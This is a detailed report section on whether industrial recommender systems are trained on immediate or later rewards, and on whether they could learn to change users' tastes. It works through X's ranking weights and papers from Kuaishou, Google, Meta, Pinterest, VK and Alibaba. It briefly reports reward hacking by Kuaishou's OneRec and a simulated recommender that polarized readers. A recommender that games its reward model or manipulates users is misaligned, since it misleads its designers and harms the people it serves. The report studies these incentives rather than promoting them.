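Users may also resist changes to their opinions by using a recommender less. According to *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), earlier models of opinion drift assumed that users always click. In the paper's model, users who always click can drift far from their original opinion. Those who gradually stop using the service drift back, and those who adjust how quickly they cut down can continue using it moderately while keeping their drift below a limit they choose.

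### Grounding the rules in psychology

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that modelers should start from effects psychologists have measured and then check whether the resulting simulations are plausible. A model in which nearly everyone ends up consuming a single kind of content probably fails that check. Curmei and colleagues note that several theoretical models predict polarization and extremism, but audits of real systems have not found effects as strong as those models imply.

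They formalize three effects, with different implications for a long-horizon recommender. The first is *mere exposure*, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In their model, each item moves the user's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards it, as in the example of topics A and B. In one experiment, people rated the shapes of fictitious products 0.2 points higher on a 7-point scale with each additional exposure, but 0.03 points higher when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. At those rates, ten exposures would add 2 points in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so a recommender's gain from showing people something they don't yet like could vary almost sevenfold with the presentation.

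*Hedonic adaptation* works in the other direction, returning enjoyment to a baseline. Listeners' ratings of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between the ten-second and one-minute marks, and ratings of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. If interest in topic B always returned to its starting level, a recommender would gain nothing from building it up. Under *operant conditioning*, people move towards content that exceeds their expectations and away from content that disappoints them, so promoting an unwelcome topic could drive users further from it.

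Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their formulas fit real recommender data. Many of the experiments lasted seconds or minutes and measured ratings, but Russell's claim requires changes that last long enough to affect later engagement.

Researchers outside the companies struggle to get the data that would settle whether deployed recommenders act on incentives to change what users want. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses data from Amazon's book recommender to look for such changes. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is higher when a recommender makes it harder for users to change their preferences. But its data are only a biased fraction of what the recommender uses.

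### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers simulate users with language models, which avoids writing an explicit formula for how tastes change. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 such agents only action and horror films. The agents rated 500 random films after scrolling through 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of action and horror films tended to rise, especially after more than 20 pages, while their ratings of very different genres generally fell. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, though an agent might also give such ratings because its recent history consists of action and horror films. *SimUSER* calls for further validation.

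The agent's design can also introduce assumptions about psychology. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each agent has a fixed base profile and a second profile that it periodically rewrites after reflecting on what it has consumed. The wording of the instructions for that reflection could affect how far the agent's tastes drift.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) tested agents that were told to be more active users but whose stated preferences were left unchanged. The agents accepted more films that did not match those preferences, particularly on later pages, where the recommendations were worse. A recommender that kept such agents browsing could appear to have broadened their tastes when they were only following the instruction to be more active.

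*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) also trains a long-horizon recommender on simulated users, but its aim is to balance variety against users' existing preferences. The simulator is built from logs, and its users can lose interest and leave. A language model picks the categories to draw from, and a reinforcement learner picks the items within them. As in the earlier example of news and comedy, such a system could do better than a myopic one without changing anyone's tastes.

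Carroll and colleagues found a gap between myopic and long-horizon recommenders, but it is still unknown whether that gap would persist with users simulated by language models. To find out, researchers would have to train one algorithm at both horizons on the same simulated users, then measure those users' tastes separately from their clicks.

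## Company papers: systems trained on immediate responses

In the simulations, a recommender's effect on its users depended partly on whether its training counted later rewards. Training for most large feeds does not count them. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, almost every social media recommender mainly ranks content by how likely the user is to engage with it. Facebook used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. TikTok appeared to combine likes, comments and play time. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, with an unclicked video counting as zero. This extended the reward from a single click to several minutes, but the reward still ended with the video. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues,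 2025) lists click-prediction loss among the common training objectives for conventional recommenders.

### A ranking score from X's published code

X has published enough of its code for readers to calculate a post's score. The formula it released in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, already combined predicted responses using weights. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the predicted probability of negative feedback had a high weight. *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the old weights as roughly −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author engages with.

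The biggest change since then is how X makes the predictions. The old system used hundreds of hand-designed features. The new one, called Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. X released code for the new system in January 2026 but withheld the weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added them on August 13.

The table shows one post's score for one user, using August weights from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The predictions are invented, and the table leaves out about fifty other terms.

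| Predicted response | Weight | Prediction | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.0200 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 0.1% | 0.0040 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.01% | −0.0059 |
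| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| Total | | | 0.0581 |

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X then multiplies the total by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, which would reduce this score to 0.044. If the same author already has a higher-scoring post in the set, X also multiplies the score by 0.625, giving 0.027. But if the user and the author follow each other and the post is an original one, X raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 and the score becomes 0.118.

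According to a comment in the code, the weights also adjust for how often people take each action, so they do not directly show how much X values it. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the ranking. In the example, a 0.01% chance of a report lowers the score slightly more than a 4% chance of a like raises it.

X keeps changing the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that by about the start of December 2026, the weight on likes had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. If the other weights stayed the same, these changes would nearly cancel out in the example, raising the total from 0.058 to 0.060.

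The same release checks whether a post has been labeled as pushing people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count for a post with the reply label, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was already active. Without such a rule, the formula rewards a post for a likely reply even if the post was written only to get replies.

None of the weights that Foreground Digital lists applies to a later visit. The closest is the weight on following the author. A follow takes one tap but has a lasting effect, because X no longer discounts that author's original posts. By rewarding predicted follows, X gives some credit for later engagement, but that credit is a fixed number that X chooses, and the formula does not include what the user does after following someone.

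Phoenix also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so it could not learn to place a decoy next to another post, as the whole-list algorithm did in Zhu and colleagues' simulation.

### OneRec's reward

Whether a recommender trained with reinforcement learning plans ahead depends on how the company defines the reward. Reinforcement learning is often associated with planning ahead, so a company's announcement that it uses it can sound like evidence for Russell's claim. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose main apps have 400 million daily users, has published several papers about such systems.

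The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's *generative recommender*. Kuaishou represents each video as a sequence of three codes, and the model generates the codes one at a time, much as a language model generates words. The model replaces the usual chain of separate models for finding and ranking candidates. Engineers first train it to predict the codes of videos in Kuaishou's logs. Because the old recommender chose those videos, this training mostly teaches the model to imitate the old recommender. The OneRec team then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to do more than imitate.

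For a sample of 1% of users, the model generates 512 videos each. A second neural network gives every video a "P-Score", and training compares the scores within the group:

advantage = (video's P-Score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group had only three videos, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are about −0.9, −0.5 and +1.4. Training makes the model more likely to generate the third video for that user and less likely to generate the other two.

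The network that produces the P-Score learns from logged responses to individual videos, such as clicks, likes and long views, so the P-Score is a blend of predicted immediate responses. In the earlier notation, it estimates r(s, a). The training objective has no term for V(s′), the value of the user's later state, so the reward for a video does not depend on whether the user ever opens the app again. OneRec is close to a contextual bandit, except that the reward in this part of its training is the user's predicted response rather than the actual one.

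Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic. When OneRec's generated videos were shown without further selection, it roughly matched the old system, with time spent rising 0.01% in the main app and 0.06% in the Lite version. When a reward model first picked the best of the generated videos, the gains were 0.54% and 1.24%, so most of the improvement came from choosing videos by predicted immediate response. Kuaishou also reports small gains in LT7, a seven-day retention measure that it used to judge the experiment but did not include in the reward. It then expanded OneRec to about 25% of requests.

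Even a one-step reward can have unwanted effects. In some experiments, the team rewarded only the predicted probability that a user would watch a video. In one version, watch time rose by about 6%, but the number of videos viewed fell by about 14%. Training on the model's own latest output, instead of its earlier version's, raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but time spent by only 0.04%. The team attributes the difference to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model learned to score well without achieving what its designers wanted.

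Without filtering, OneRec also showed many more videos from content farms, which mostly repost and clip other people's material. Reducing the reward for these videos cut their exposure by 9.59% without hurting watch time. Training favored content the company did not want, although nothing in the objective rewarded changing users' preferences.

### OneRec-V2 and real feedback

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns of reward hacking, in which a model trained against a reward model may exploit the reward model's biases without improving the recommendations. OneRec-V2 therefore uses people's actual behavior as the reward.

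Raw watch time would favor long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. For example, a 40-second video might be compared with the 20 videos lasting 32 to 64 seconds that the user watched earlier. If the user watches it for at least as long as they watched 18 of those 20, its score is 0.9. Videos in the top quarter of scores in each training batch get a reward of +1, videos the user explicitly dislikes get −1, and all others get 0.

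This reward also covers only the current video, so it seems to provide little incentive to cause lasting changes in users. It even limits what a recommender could gain by making someone a heavier viewer, because it compares users with their own past viewing. If a person started watching every video for twice as long, their scores would rise at first, then return to their usual level as the new viewings entered their history.

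In a week-long A/B test, V2 increased time spent by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in Lite, compared with the first version. These gains reflect a new model design as well as the new reward.

Using real feedback removes the errors of a reward model, but watch time is still an imperfect measure of what people want. When the team used this reward to train V2 only on videos the old system had chosen, watch time in the main app rose by 1.05% but comments fell by 4.98%. When the team added videos that OneRec had chosen, comments rose by 6.39% instead. This also made the retraining loop more direct, because the model now learned from responses to its own recommendations.

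V2 had other side effects in a separate test where it handled all requests. Likes, comments and other interactions rose sharply, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite. A reward for immediate responses gives no credit for showing a new video to learn who might like it. Over time, such a system could also change the supply of videos if creators stop posting when nobody sees their work.

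### Shopping, and rewards added at serving time

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OneMall*, apply a similar approach to shopping on Kuaishou. Their reward comes from the ranking model already in use:

reward = Pr(click) + 30 · Pr(click and purchase) + expected sales value

For the top ten candidates after reinforcement learning, the average predictions were a 7.874% chance of a click, a 0.266% chance of a click and purchase, and a sales value of 0.1020 on the paper's scale. These give 0.0787 + 0.0798 + 0.1020 = 0.2605, almost exactly the reported reward of 0.2607. The paper's general formula allows for more terms, but these three account for the whole result, so there was no extra reward for later visits. The reward before reinforcement learning was 0.2493, and most of the increase came from the purchase term.

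Kuaishou has deployed OneMall on services with more than 400 million daily users. In A/B tests, OneMall increased the value of sales by 14.7% for product listings, 10.3% for short videos and 4.9% for live streams. The tests compared whole systems, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Engineers can also add a reward after training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, leave the generator unchanged and use a separate model to guide it as it produces each code. They rank the possible codes by

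ln P + R / β

where P is the generator's probability for a code, R is its estimated reward and β controls how closely the system follows the generator. Suppose one code has P = 0.5 and R = 0, and another has P = 0.2 and R = 1. At β = 1, their scores are −0.69 and −0.61, so the system prefers the second. At β = 2, the second scores −1.11 and the system prefers the first.

The rewards in this system, which Kuaishou has also deployed, are immediate responses such as clicks, long views, follows and gifts. Engineers can change these rewards without retraining the generator. To know what a recommender optimizes, an outsider would therefore need to examine both its training objective and the rule that picks its output.

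### Bandits and predictions of return visits

Contextual bandits suit narrow choices, such as which picture to show for a film or which item to put in a particular slot. X's code includes an optional bandit for exploration. Its reward is a like, and it compares posts without adapting to each user. In the August release, X could lift one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The bandit, which was off by default, would choose that post by drawing a plausible like rate for each candidate and picking the highest. Suppose one post has 2 likes from 20 views and another has 90 from 900. Both have a like rate of 10%, but the first post's true rate is less certain, so its draws vary more and it sometimes wins by a wide margin. Showing it then helps X estimate its true rate.

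How far ahead a bandit looks also depends on its *reward window*, the period after a choice in which outcomes count towards the reward. A longer window doesn't necessarily reward changing the user. If a shopper buys a lamp two days after clicking on it, a bandit whose reward counts the purchase still learns only whether people want the lamp. But if the reward counts everything the shopper does on the site for the next month, it also includes any effect the lamp had on their later interests.

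Engineers can avoid a long wait to observe later behavior by adding a prediction of it to the immediate reward. For example, a news app that chooses one lead story per user might count a return visit the next day as half a click.

| Lead story | Chance of a click | Chance of a return visit | Reward: click only | Reward: click plus half the return chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news | 12% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.420 |
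| First part of a series | 10% | 65% | 0.10 | 0.425 |

A bandit rewarded only for clicks chooses the celebrity story. If its reward also includes a prediction of whether the user will return, it chooses the series, which gets fewer clicks today but makes a visit tomorrow more likely. Its discount factor is still 0, but the prediction partly substitutes for V(s′), so the training can reward the bandit for changing the user. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' experiment with language models showed the same weakness in one-step training.

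The prediction may also be wrong about cause and effect. If loyal readers usually see the series, a model trained on past logs may attribute return visits to the series that would have happened anyway. The bandit would then promote it without making anyone more likely to return or changing anyone's tastes.

OneRec-V2's reward is a weaker proxy for retention. The team chose watch time partly because it closely tracks time spent in the app and LT7, but the reward for a video depends only on how long the user watches it and whether they dislike it. A video that made the user more interested in tomorrow's recommendations would get no extra reward for that effect. A reward based on predicted return visits could include it, so the two proxies create different incentives even though both are meant to improve retention.

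### Which incentives these designs reveal

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, all these designs reveal incentives to get an immediate response, which could lead to manipulation. But the published objectives of OneRec, OneRec-V2 and OneMall and the weights listed for X include no reward for what users do later, after their preferences have changed. By themselves, these objectives and weights therefore do not reveal the incentive in Russell's claim.

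A model could still come to give up immediate responses in exchange for more responses later. The cause could be a misleading correlation, logs from a system that planned ahead, or an outer loop, such as engineers using A/B test results to choose weights. None of these would be visible in the reward's definition.

The OneRec-V2 team considers its system's lack of a long-term reward a shortcoming. The system relies on rules that link short-term responses to long-term returns, and the team says it plans to work towards a model that optimizes long-term value directly.

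## Company papers: systems trained on later rewards

The OneRec-V2 team wants to optimize long-term value directly, and another system at Kuaishou is already designed to do so. It adjusts how the main app ranks videos, and its reward depends on how soon people open the app again. Google and Tencent have also launched recommenders trained on later rewards, and Meta and Pinterest have tested them on tens of millions of people. Training credits these systems' recommendations for what the user does afterwards, so it can reward recommendations that change the user.

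### Early systems at Facebook and YouTube

In 2018 Facebook described Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform it used for notifications and other tasks. Around the same time, Google researchers built a recommender for YouTube using REINFORCE, the training method also used in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test.

A recommender like this learns from logs in which an older system chose the items. To correct for that, engineers weight each logged choice by the new system's probability of making it, divided by the old system's. A full correction for a session of ten items multiplies ten ratios. If each ratio were 2, the session would get 1,024 times its normal weight, and a few sessions could dominate training. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) that the earlier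 method kept only the ratio for the current item. It credited that item with later rewards but didn't correct for the different choices the new system would have made later.

YouTube's home page shows several videos at once, which makes planning harder because there are so many combinations. Even with only 20 videos to choose from, there are 1,140 ways to pick three. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoided valuing each combination separately. Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term engagement that follows a click on each video, and ranks videos by

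immediate appeal × long-term engagement if clicked

The existing system used immediate engagement in place of the second factor. Ie and colleagues used the same network structure and inputs for SlateQ. In a three-week live test, SlateQ significantly increased engagement time. Little else differed between the two systems, so the longer horizon is the most likely cause.

The live version made a *one-step improvement*. It estimated what would happen if it chose the next set of videos and the current system chose everything after that. This method gives little credit to strategies that need several coordinated steps. But retraining on the new system's logs repeats the improvement, so longer strategies could emerge over many rounds.

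### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

Kuaishou's ranking formula combines the outputs of eight models, which predict watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, shares, comments and visits to the creator's page. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, a learner trained to choose the weight of each prediction, between 0 and 4, whenever the app requests more videos. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores. RLUR's inputs include the user's age, gender, location and statistics on past behavior, as well as the videos and responses from the last three requests.

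RLUR tries to minimize

T₁ + γ · T₂ + γ² · T₃ + …

where each T is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next, and γ is 0.95. Cai and colleagues apply the discount only between sessions. If they applied it at every request, the return after a 50-request session would have only about 8% of its full weight at the start of that session.

With this objective, a recommendation that delays the next visit by 19 minutes is worthwhile if it brings every later visit forward by more than one minute. The objective therefore creates a clear incentive to make people open the app more often. It could reward stronger habits, new tastes or simply a good list of creators to follow.

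Cai and colleagues used a reward that may weaken this incentive. They divide each return time by a predicted return time because return times vary so much between people. A user who comes back after 5 hours when the model predicted 10 gets a value of 0.5, and lower is better. But if the model later predicts 5 hours for this user, the value goes back to 1. A lasting change in habits would then improve the reward only until the prediction adjusted. RLUR's training also rewards watch time and interactions.

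In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared RLUR with a standard method of searching for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, app openings were 0.45% higher with RLUR, daily users were 0.2% higher, and the share of users who returned the next day was up 0.053%. Kuaishou has fully launched the system.

The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until about day 100. Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to RLUR's training, which continued during the test. A gradual change in users' tastes could also produce a gain that builds over months, but the sudden rise after day 80 fits an improvement in RLUR better.

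Tencent had already deployed a similar system on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems*, also used reinforcement learning to choose ranking weights, and reported 2.55% more time in the app. They considered later rewards partly because "the current recommendation may affect user preference later". Their system maximizes rewards only within a session, but the reward includes some information about later visits, because they chose how much each response counts by studying how it related to later time in the app.

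### Meta's auction system

Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a Meta system in which advertisers bid for the chance to show an item. The existing system multiplies the bid by the predicted chance of a *conversion*, meaning the response the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a subscription. Xu and colleagues added an estimate of the conversions that would follow over about two weeks:

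new score = 0.04 · (bid × predicted conversion rate) + 0.96 · estimated conversions over time

The weight of 0.96 is misleading because the two quantities are on different scales. Xu and colleagues set it so that the second term contributes at most 8% of the score. If that limit holds for every item, the system will never choose an item whose auction score is more than 8% below the best one available, so it can give up only a little money now for conversions later.

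The training data cover 15 days of each user's activity, which Xu and colleagues equate to a γ of about 0.8 per day. The estimate assumes that the ordinary auction makes all later choices, so the method makes a one-step improvement, as SlateQ does. They tested the system for six weeks on about 40 million people, with a control group of the same size. Conversions rose by 4% to 10%, while the number of items shown stayed about the same.

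Xu and colleagues write that a good policy increases long-run conversions "by transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". This describes an incentive in the formal sense. The value of the user's next state, V(s′), is higher when the user is more likely to convert, so training gives an item credit for moving users into such states.

But a "state" is everything the system knows about a user, not just their tastes. Someone might see an ad for a tent on Monday, compare prices during the week and be ready to buy on Friday. That person has moved to a state in which they are more likely to buy, without liking camping any more than before. Xu and colleagues' model assumes that users' interests "evolve exogenously", meaning independently of the recommendations. If some ads did change people's interests, though, the system could still learn from the effect, because the later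 purchases would appear in the logs and raise its estimates for those ads.

Looking ahead may not be the main cause of the rise in conversions. The added term includes immediate conversions and ignores bids, so it favors items that many people respond to over items with high bids. A version with γ = 0 might therefore also have increased conversions. Xu and colleagues compared their system only with the existing auction, so the effect of looking ahead is unknown.

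### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

Google later launched a long-horizon system on YouTube's watch page, where suggestions appear beside the current video, and then on the home page and Shorts. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network with about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its inputs are other models' predictions, such as the chance of a click, and details such as the user's demographics and the video's topic. It trains continuously on the past few days of activity, and its main reward is users' satisfaction with the videos they watch.

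The first version ranked videos by

chance of a click × (future reward after a click − future reward after leaving the list)

Suppose the reward is minutes watched, and a user who ignores the suggestions will find something else on YouTube and watch for 10 more minutes. Clicking on video A leads to 12 more minutes, and clicking on video B leads to 15. The chance of a click is 30% for A and 15% for B. Each video's score is its chance of a click times the minutes it adds to the 10 the user would watch anyway. A scores 0.3 · 2 = 0.6 and B scores 0.15 · 5 = 0.75, so B ranks first. If the system didn't subtract those 10 minutes, the scores would be 3.6 and 2.25, and A would rank first.

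This version beat the previous formula by 0.21% on a measure of long-term satisfaction. The next version gained another 0.66% by also predicting whether an item would make people leave the list. It replaced the chance of a click with the chance of a click divided by the chance of either clicking or leaving. If 8% of people click on an item and 2% leave when they reach it, the item gets 0.8. If 10% click and 10% leave, it gets 0.5.

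About three quarters of the combined gain therefore came from a better model of how people react to the list in front of them. In another test, Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving the list to zero. Overall satisfaction fell by 0.46%, although satisfaction from watch-page suggestions rose by 0.2%. So some of the system's benefit comes from not drawing viewers away from better choices elsewhere on YouTube. Both improvements can occur without changing viewers' tastes.

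### Newer systems

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" between a user and a creator. For each user-creator pair, the system chooses a number that raises or lowers the ranking of that creator's content for that user. It learns from a progression of responses, from clicks to longer views, follows and gifts of money.

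Li and colleagues tested their system on 20% of the users of Kwai's live-streaming feed. Revenue rose by 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and new followers increased by 8.28%. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, weekly retention rose by only 0.021%. They report these live tests but not a full launch.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that Pinterest trained entirely on simulated sessions. The simulator was an existing model of users' immediate responses. At each step, it predicted the user's response to a video and added both to the user's recent history before predicting the response to the next video. The reward was the predicted chance that the user would save the video, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.75.

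In a live test on 40 million users, Ben Ayed and colleagues compared this system with one that ranked videos by the same prediction without looking ahead. Saves rose by 3.69% and views of at least 10 seconds by 15.81%. The test isolates the effect of looking ahead fairly well, but the baseline ranked for only one kind of response, so the gain over a full production system could be smaller. They do not report a permanent launch.

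Matveev and colleagues, at the Russian company VK, trained a music recommender on logged sessions with γ at 0.9. They corrected for up to ten successive choices instead of one. Their best offline estimate of the reward per session was 0.631, compared with 0.618 for a model trained to predict which tracks people would like or play to the end. After training, they added a planning step that simulates several sequences of eight tracks and plays the first track of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. With planning, the ordinary model matched the long-horizon one, though they used the same user model to choose the sequences and to score them. VK has not deployed the system, and all the results are offline.

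*DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, direct causal effect optimization, which Alibaba has deployed in e-commerce search. One network combines 17 predictions into a score for each product. A second network estimates how a 5% increase in a user's average score would affect that user's spending over four days. Training adjusts the first network to maximize this estimated effect. In a 41-day test, the value of sales was 0.36% higher than with a conventional prediction of immediate sales.

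The method estimates the effect with the number of products each user sees fixed at 100. Training therefore does not reward the system for getting people to browse more, although the live test would include any extra spending that resulted. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the window from one day to four, the weight on predicted clicks rose from 0.33 to 0.40. They suggest that the system encourages more exploration when it optimizes sales over a longer period.

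| System | Main information about the user | What it chooses | Later reward | Horizon | Result and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube SlateQ, Ie and colleagues | History, past responses, fixed attributes | A score for each video | Engagement | A limited number of days | More engagement time; live test |
| Tencent, Zhang, Qi and colleagues | Profile and last 500 videos | Ranking weights | Watching, likes, shares and similar | One session | App time +2.55%; deployed |
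| Kuaishou RLUR, Cai and colleagues | Profile, statistics, last three requests | Eight ranking weights | Time until return | γ = 0.95 per session | App openings +0.45%; deployed |
| Meta, Xu and colleagues | Demographics, history, interests | Up to 8% of each item's score | Conversions | 15 days, γ ≈ 0.8 per day | Conversions +4% to +10%; live test |
| YouTube Learned Ranking Function, Wu and colleagues | Demographics and predicted responses | A score for each video | Satisfaction | Data from the past few days | +0.21%, then +0.66%; deployed |
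| Kuaishou and Kwai, Li and colleagues | History with one creator | One weight per user and creator | Clicks, views, follows, gifts | Repeated encounters with a creator | Live-stream revenue +38.64%; live tests |
| Pinterest RecoMind, Ben Ayed and colleagues | Interests and recent responses | A score for each video | Predicted saves | One session, γ = 0.75 per video | Saves +3.69%; live test |
| VK, Matveev and colleagues | Listening history | Each track | Likes and listening | One session, γ = 0.9 per track | Best offline estimates; not deployed |
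| Alibaba DCEO, Zhang, Dong and colleagues | Profile, purchases, search query | Weights on 17 predictions | Sales | Four days | Sales value +0.36%; deployed |

### How far ahead the training counts

Freitas-Groff doubted that any system in 2021 could learn to change its users, because the benefit would be too small to distinguish from noise. As a rough test of that objection, the next table uses the companies' own settings to show how quickly later rewards lose weight. The last column assumes that a recommendation reduces reward by 100 units now and increases it by a small, constant amount at every later step.

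| System | One step | γ | Steps until a reward has less than a tenth of its weight | Gain per step needed to repay the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou RLUR | A session | 0.95 | 45 | 5.3 |
| VK | A track | 0.9 | 22 | 11.1 |
| Meta | A day | 0.8 | 11 | 25 |
| Pinterest RecoMind | A video | 0.75 | 9 | 33.3 |

For someone who opens Kuaishou five times a day, 45 sessions take nine days. The two longest horizons in this table are therefore about a week and a half. Pinterest's horizon of nine videos may last only a few minutes. None of these systems would give up any earlier reward for a benefit that began three months later. At Meta's γ, a conversion 90 days away has about two billionths of the weight of one today.

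The companies' horizons are therefore much too short for a plan to radicalize someone over a year, but long enough to reward changes that bring gains within days. A series of such changes could take a user a long way, because each step would be rewarded separately and the system would not have to plan the whole series. Horizons may also lengthen. Xu and colleagues were working on a 60-day window, which by their rule implies a γ of about 0.94. A gain of only about 6 per day would then be enough to offset a loss of 100.

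### Finding the effect in noisy data

A system also has to detect the later benefit. Cai and colleagues point out that whether people return depends on many things besides the recommendations, including news events and the day of the week. If 60% of users return the next day, the relative increase of 0.053% in RLUR's results would raise this to about 60.03%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference from a single day's data would take about 37 million users in each group. That increase came from changing every ranking decision for months, and the effect of one kind of video would normally be much smaller.

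Companies with hundreds of millions of users can collect that much data, so their systems can learn despite the noise, but the noise limits how specific the lessons can be. A system could learn that following accounts tends to bring people back, but it would have much more trouble learning which video would make a particular kind of user more valuable next week.

The engineering in these papers suggests that noise is a serious obstacle. Ben Ayed and colleagues found that their system learned nothing from 500,000 samples when the reward was a yes or no, but improved steadily when it was a predicted probability. In Li and colleagues' data, only about one interaction in 10,000 led to a gift, so they used more common responses to help the system learn. They could match consecutive encounters between a user and a creator only 47% of the time, and had to predict the missing ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement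 Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in general as brittle and dependent on large amounts of data and accurate simulators.

Even with more data, a system could still credit a recommendation with later activity that would have happened anyway, like that of the news app's loyal readers in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between users could bias DCEO's estimates.

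Some later benefits are still measurable despite the noise. SlateQ beat a short-sighted system with the same network and inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two simplified versions of RLUR on simulated users. The average time until users returned was 2.00 days with γ = 0 and 1.96 days with γ = 0.9. Both versions counted the return after the current session, so this small gain came from also counting later returns.

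### What a small system could learn to do

Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated recommender polarized readers by showing them political posts from the opposing side. RLUR could not directly use this strategy, because its eight weights apply to every candidate video and none refers to a topic or political leaning. At most, it could raise the weight on comments for a user who was likely to comment on such posts, but that would also promote everything else the user might comment on.

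Eight weights can still influence what a user does later. Suppose the predictions for video A are 0.30 for watching and 0.01 for a follow, and those for video B are 0.25 and 0.04. With both weights at 1, A ranks higher, 0.31 to 0.29. If the weight on follows rises to 3, B ranks higher, 0.37 to 0.33. RLUR could learn to raise that weight for new users because people who follow more creators have more reasons to return. This would make users more valuable, mostly by changing what the app can offer them.

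The Learned Ranking Function can score individual videos, but its 10,000 parameters are probably too few to learn very detailed strategies. By comparison, SlateQ's network had about 2.75 million connections between its hidden layers alone. But the Learned Ranking Function's inputs come from much larger models, and a crude strategy needs few parameters. To promote a topic that keeps people watching, it would only have to learn that clicks on that topic tend to precede more viewing, without representing why.

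SlateQ, RecoMind and Meta's system have larger networks or more detailed information about items, so they could in principle learn more targeted strategies, but each is limited in another way. SlateQ's live test and Meta's system made one-step improvements, and Meta also capped the long-run term. RecoMind's simulator keeps its description of the user's general interests fixed and ends with the session, so training cannot reward a change that lasts beyond the session.

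Freitas-Groff's objection therefore looks strong when applied to slow or personalized manipulation. It is weaker for broad strategies that produce results within days, since these systems have enough data and flexibility to find some of them. The strategies they have found may not include changing people's tastes, since the reported gains have several more ordinary explanations.

### Other explanations of the gains

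Some of the gain may come from fitting the ranking to each person and moment. Zhang, Qi and colleagues point out that common ways of searching for ranking weights can't produce different weights for different users. A learner that chooses new weights at every request could do better even if it ignored later rewards. It might favor short videos when someone has only a few minutes, or familiar creators when they are about to leave.

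An ad can also lead to a purchase days later. If someone sees a tent ad on Monday and buys the tent on Friday, Meta's system could give the ad credit for the purchase, which a system that counts only immediate purchases would miss.

Greater variety is another possible explanation for longer sessions. On simulated users, Li and colleagues' system got clicks on 50% of its recommendations, compared with 59% for a standard ranking model. But its sessions lasted about 13 requests instead of 2, and its recommendations scored 0.88 for diversity instead of 0.06. A planning system would accept a lower click rate in exchange for longer sessions. The most likely reason the sessions were longer is that the simulated users stayed longer when they saw a wider range of creators.

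People also tire of similar items, as the experiments on songs and paintings showed. Spacing those items out could keep someone watching without lastingly changing their taste. Variety seems a less likely explanation for RecoMind's gains, because Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in their measures of diversity, but those measures might not detect a better order of the same items.

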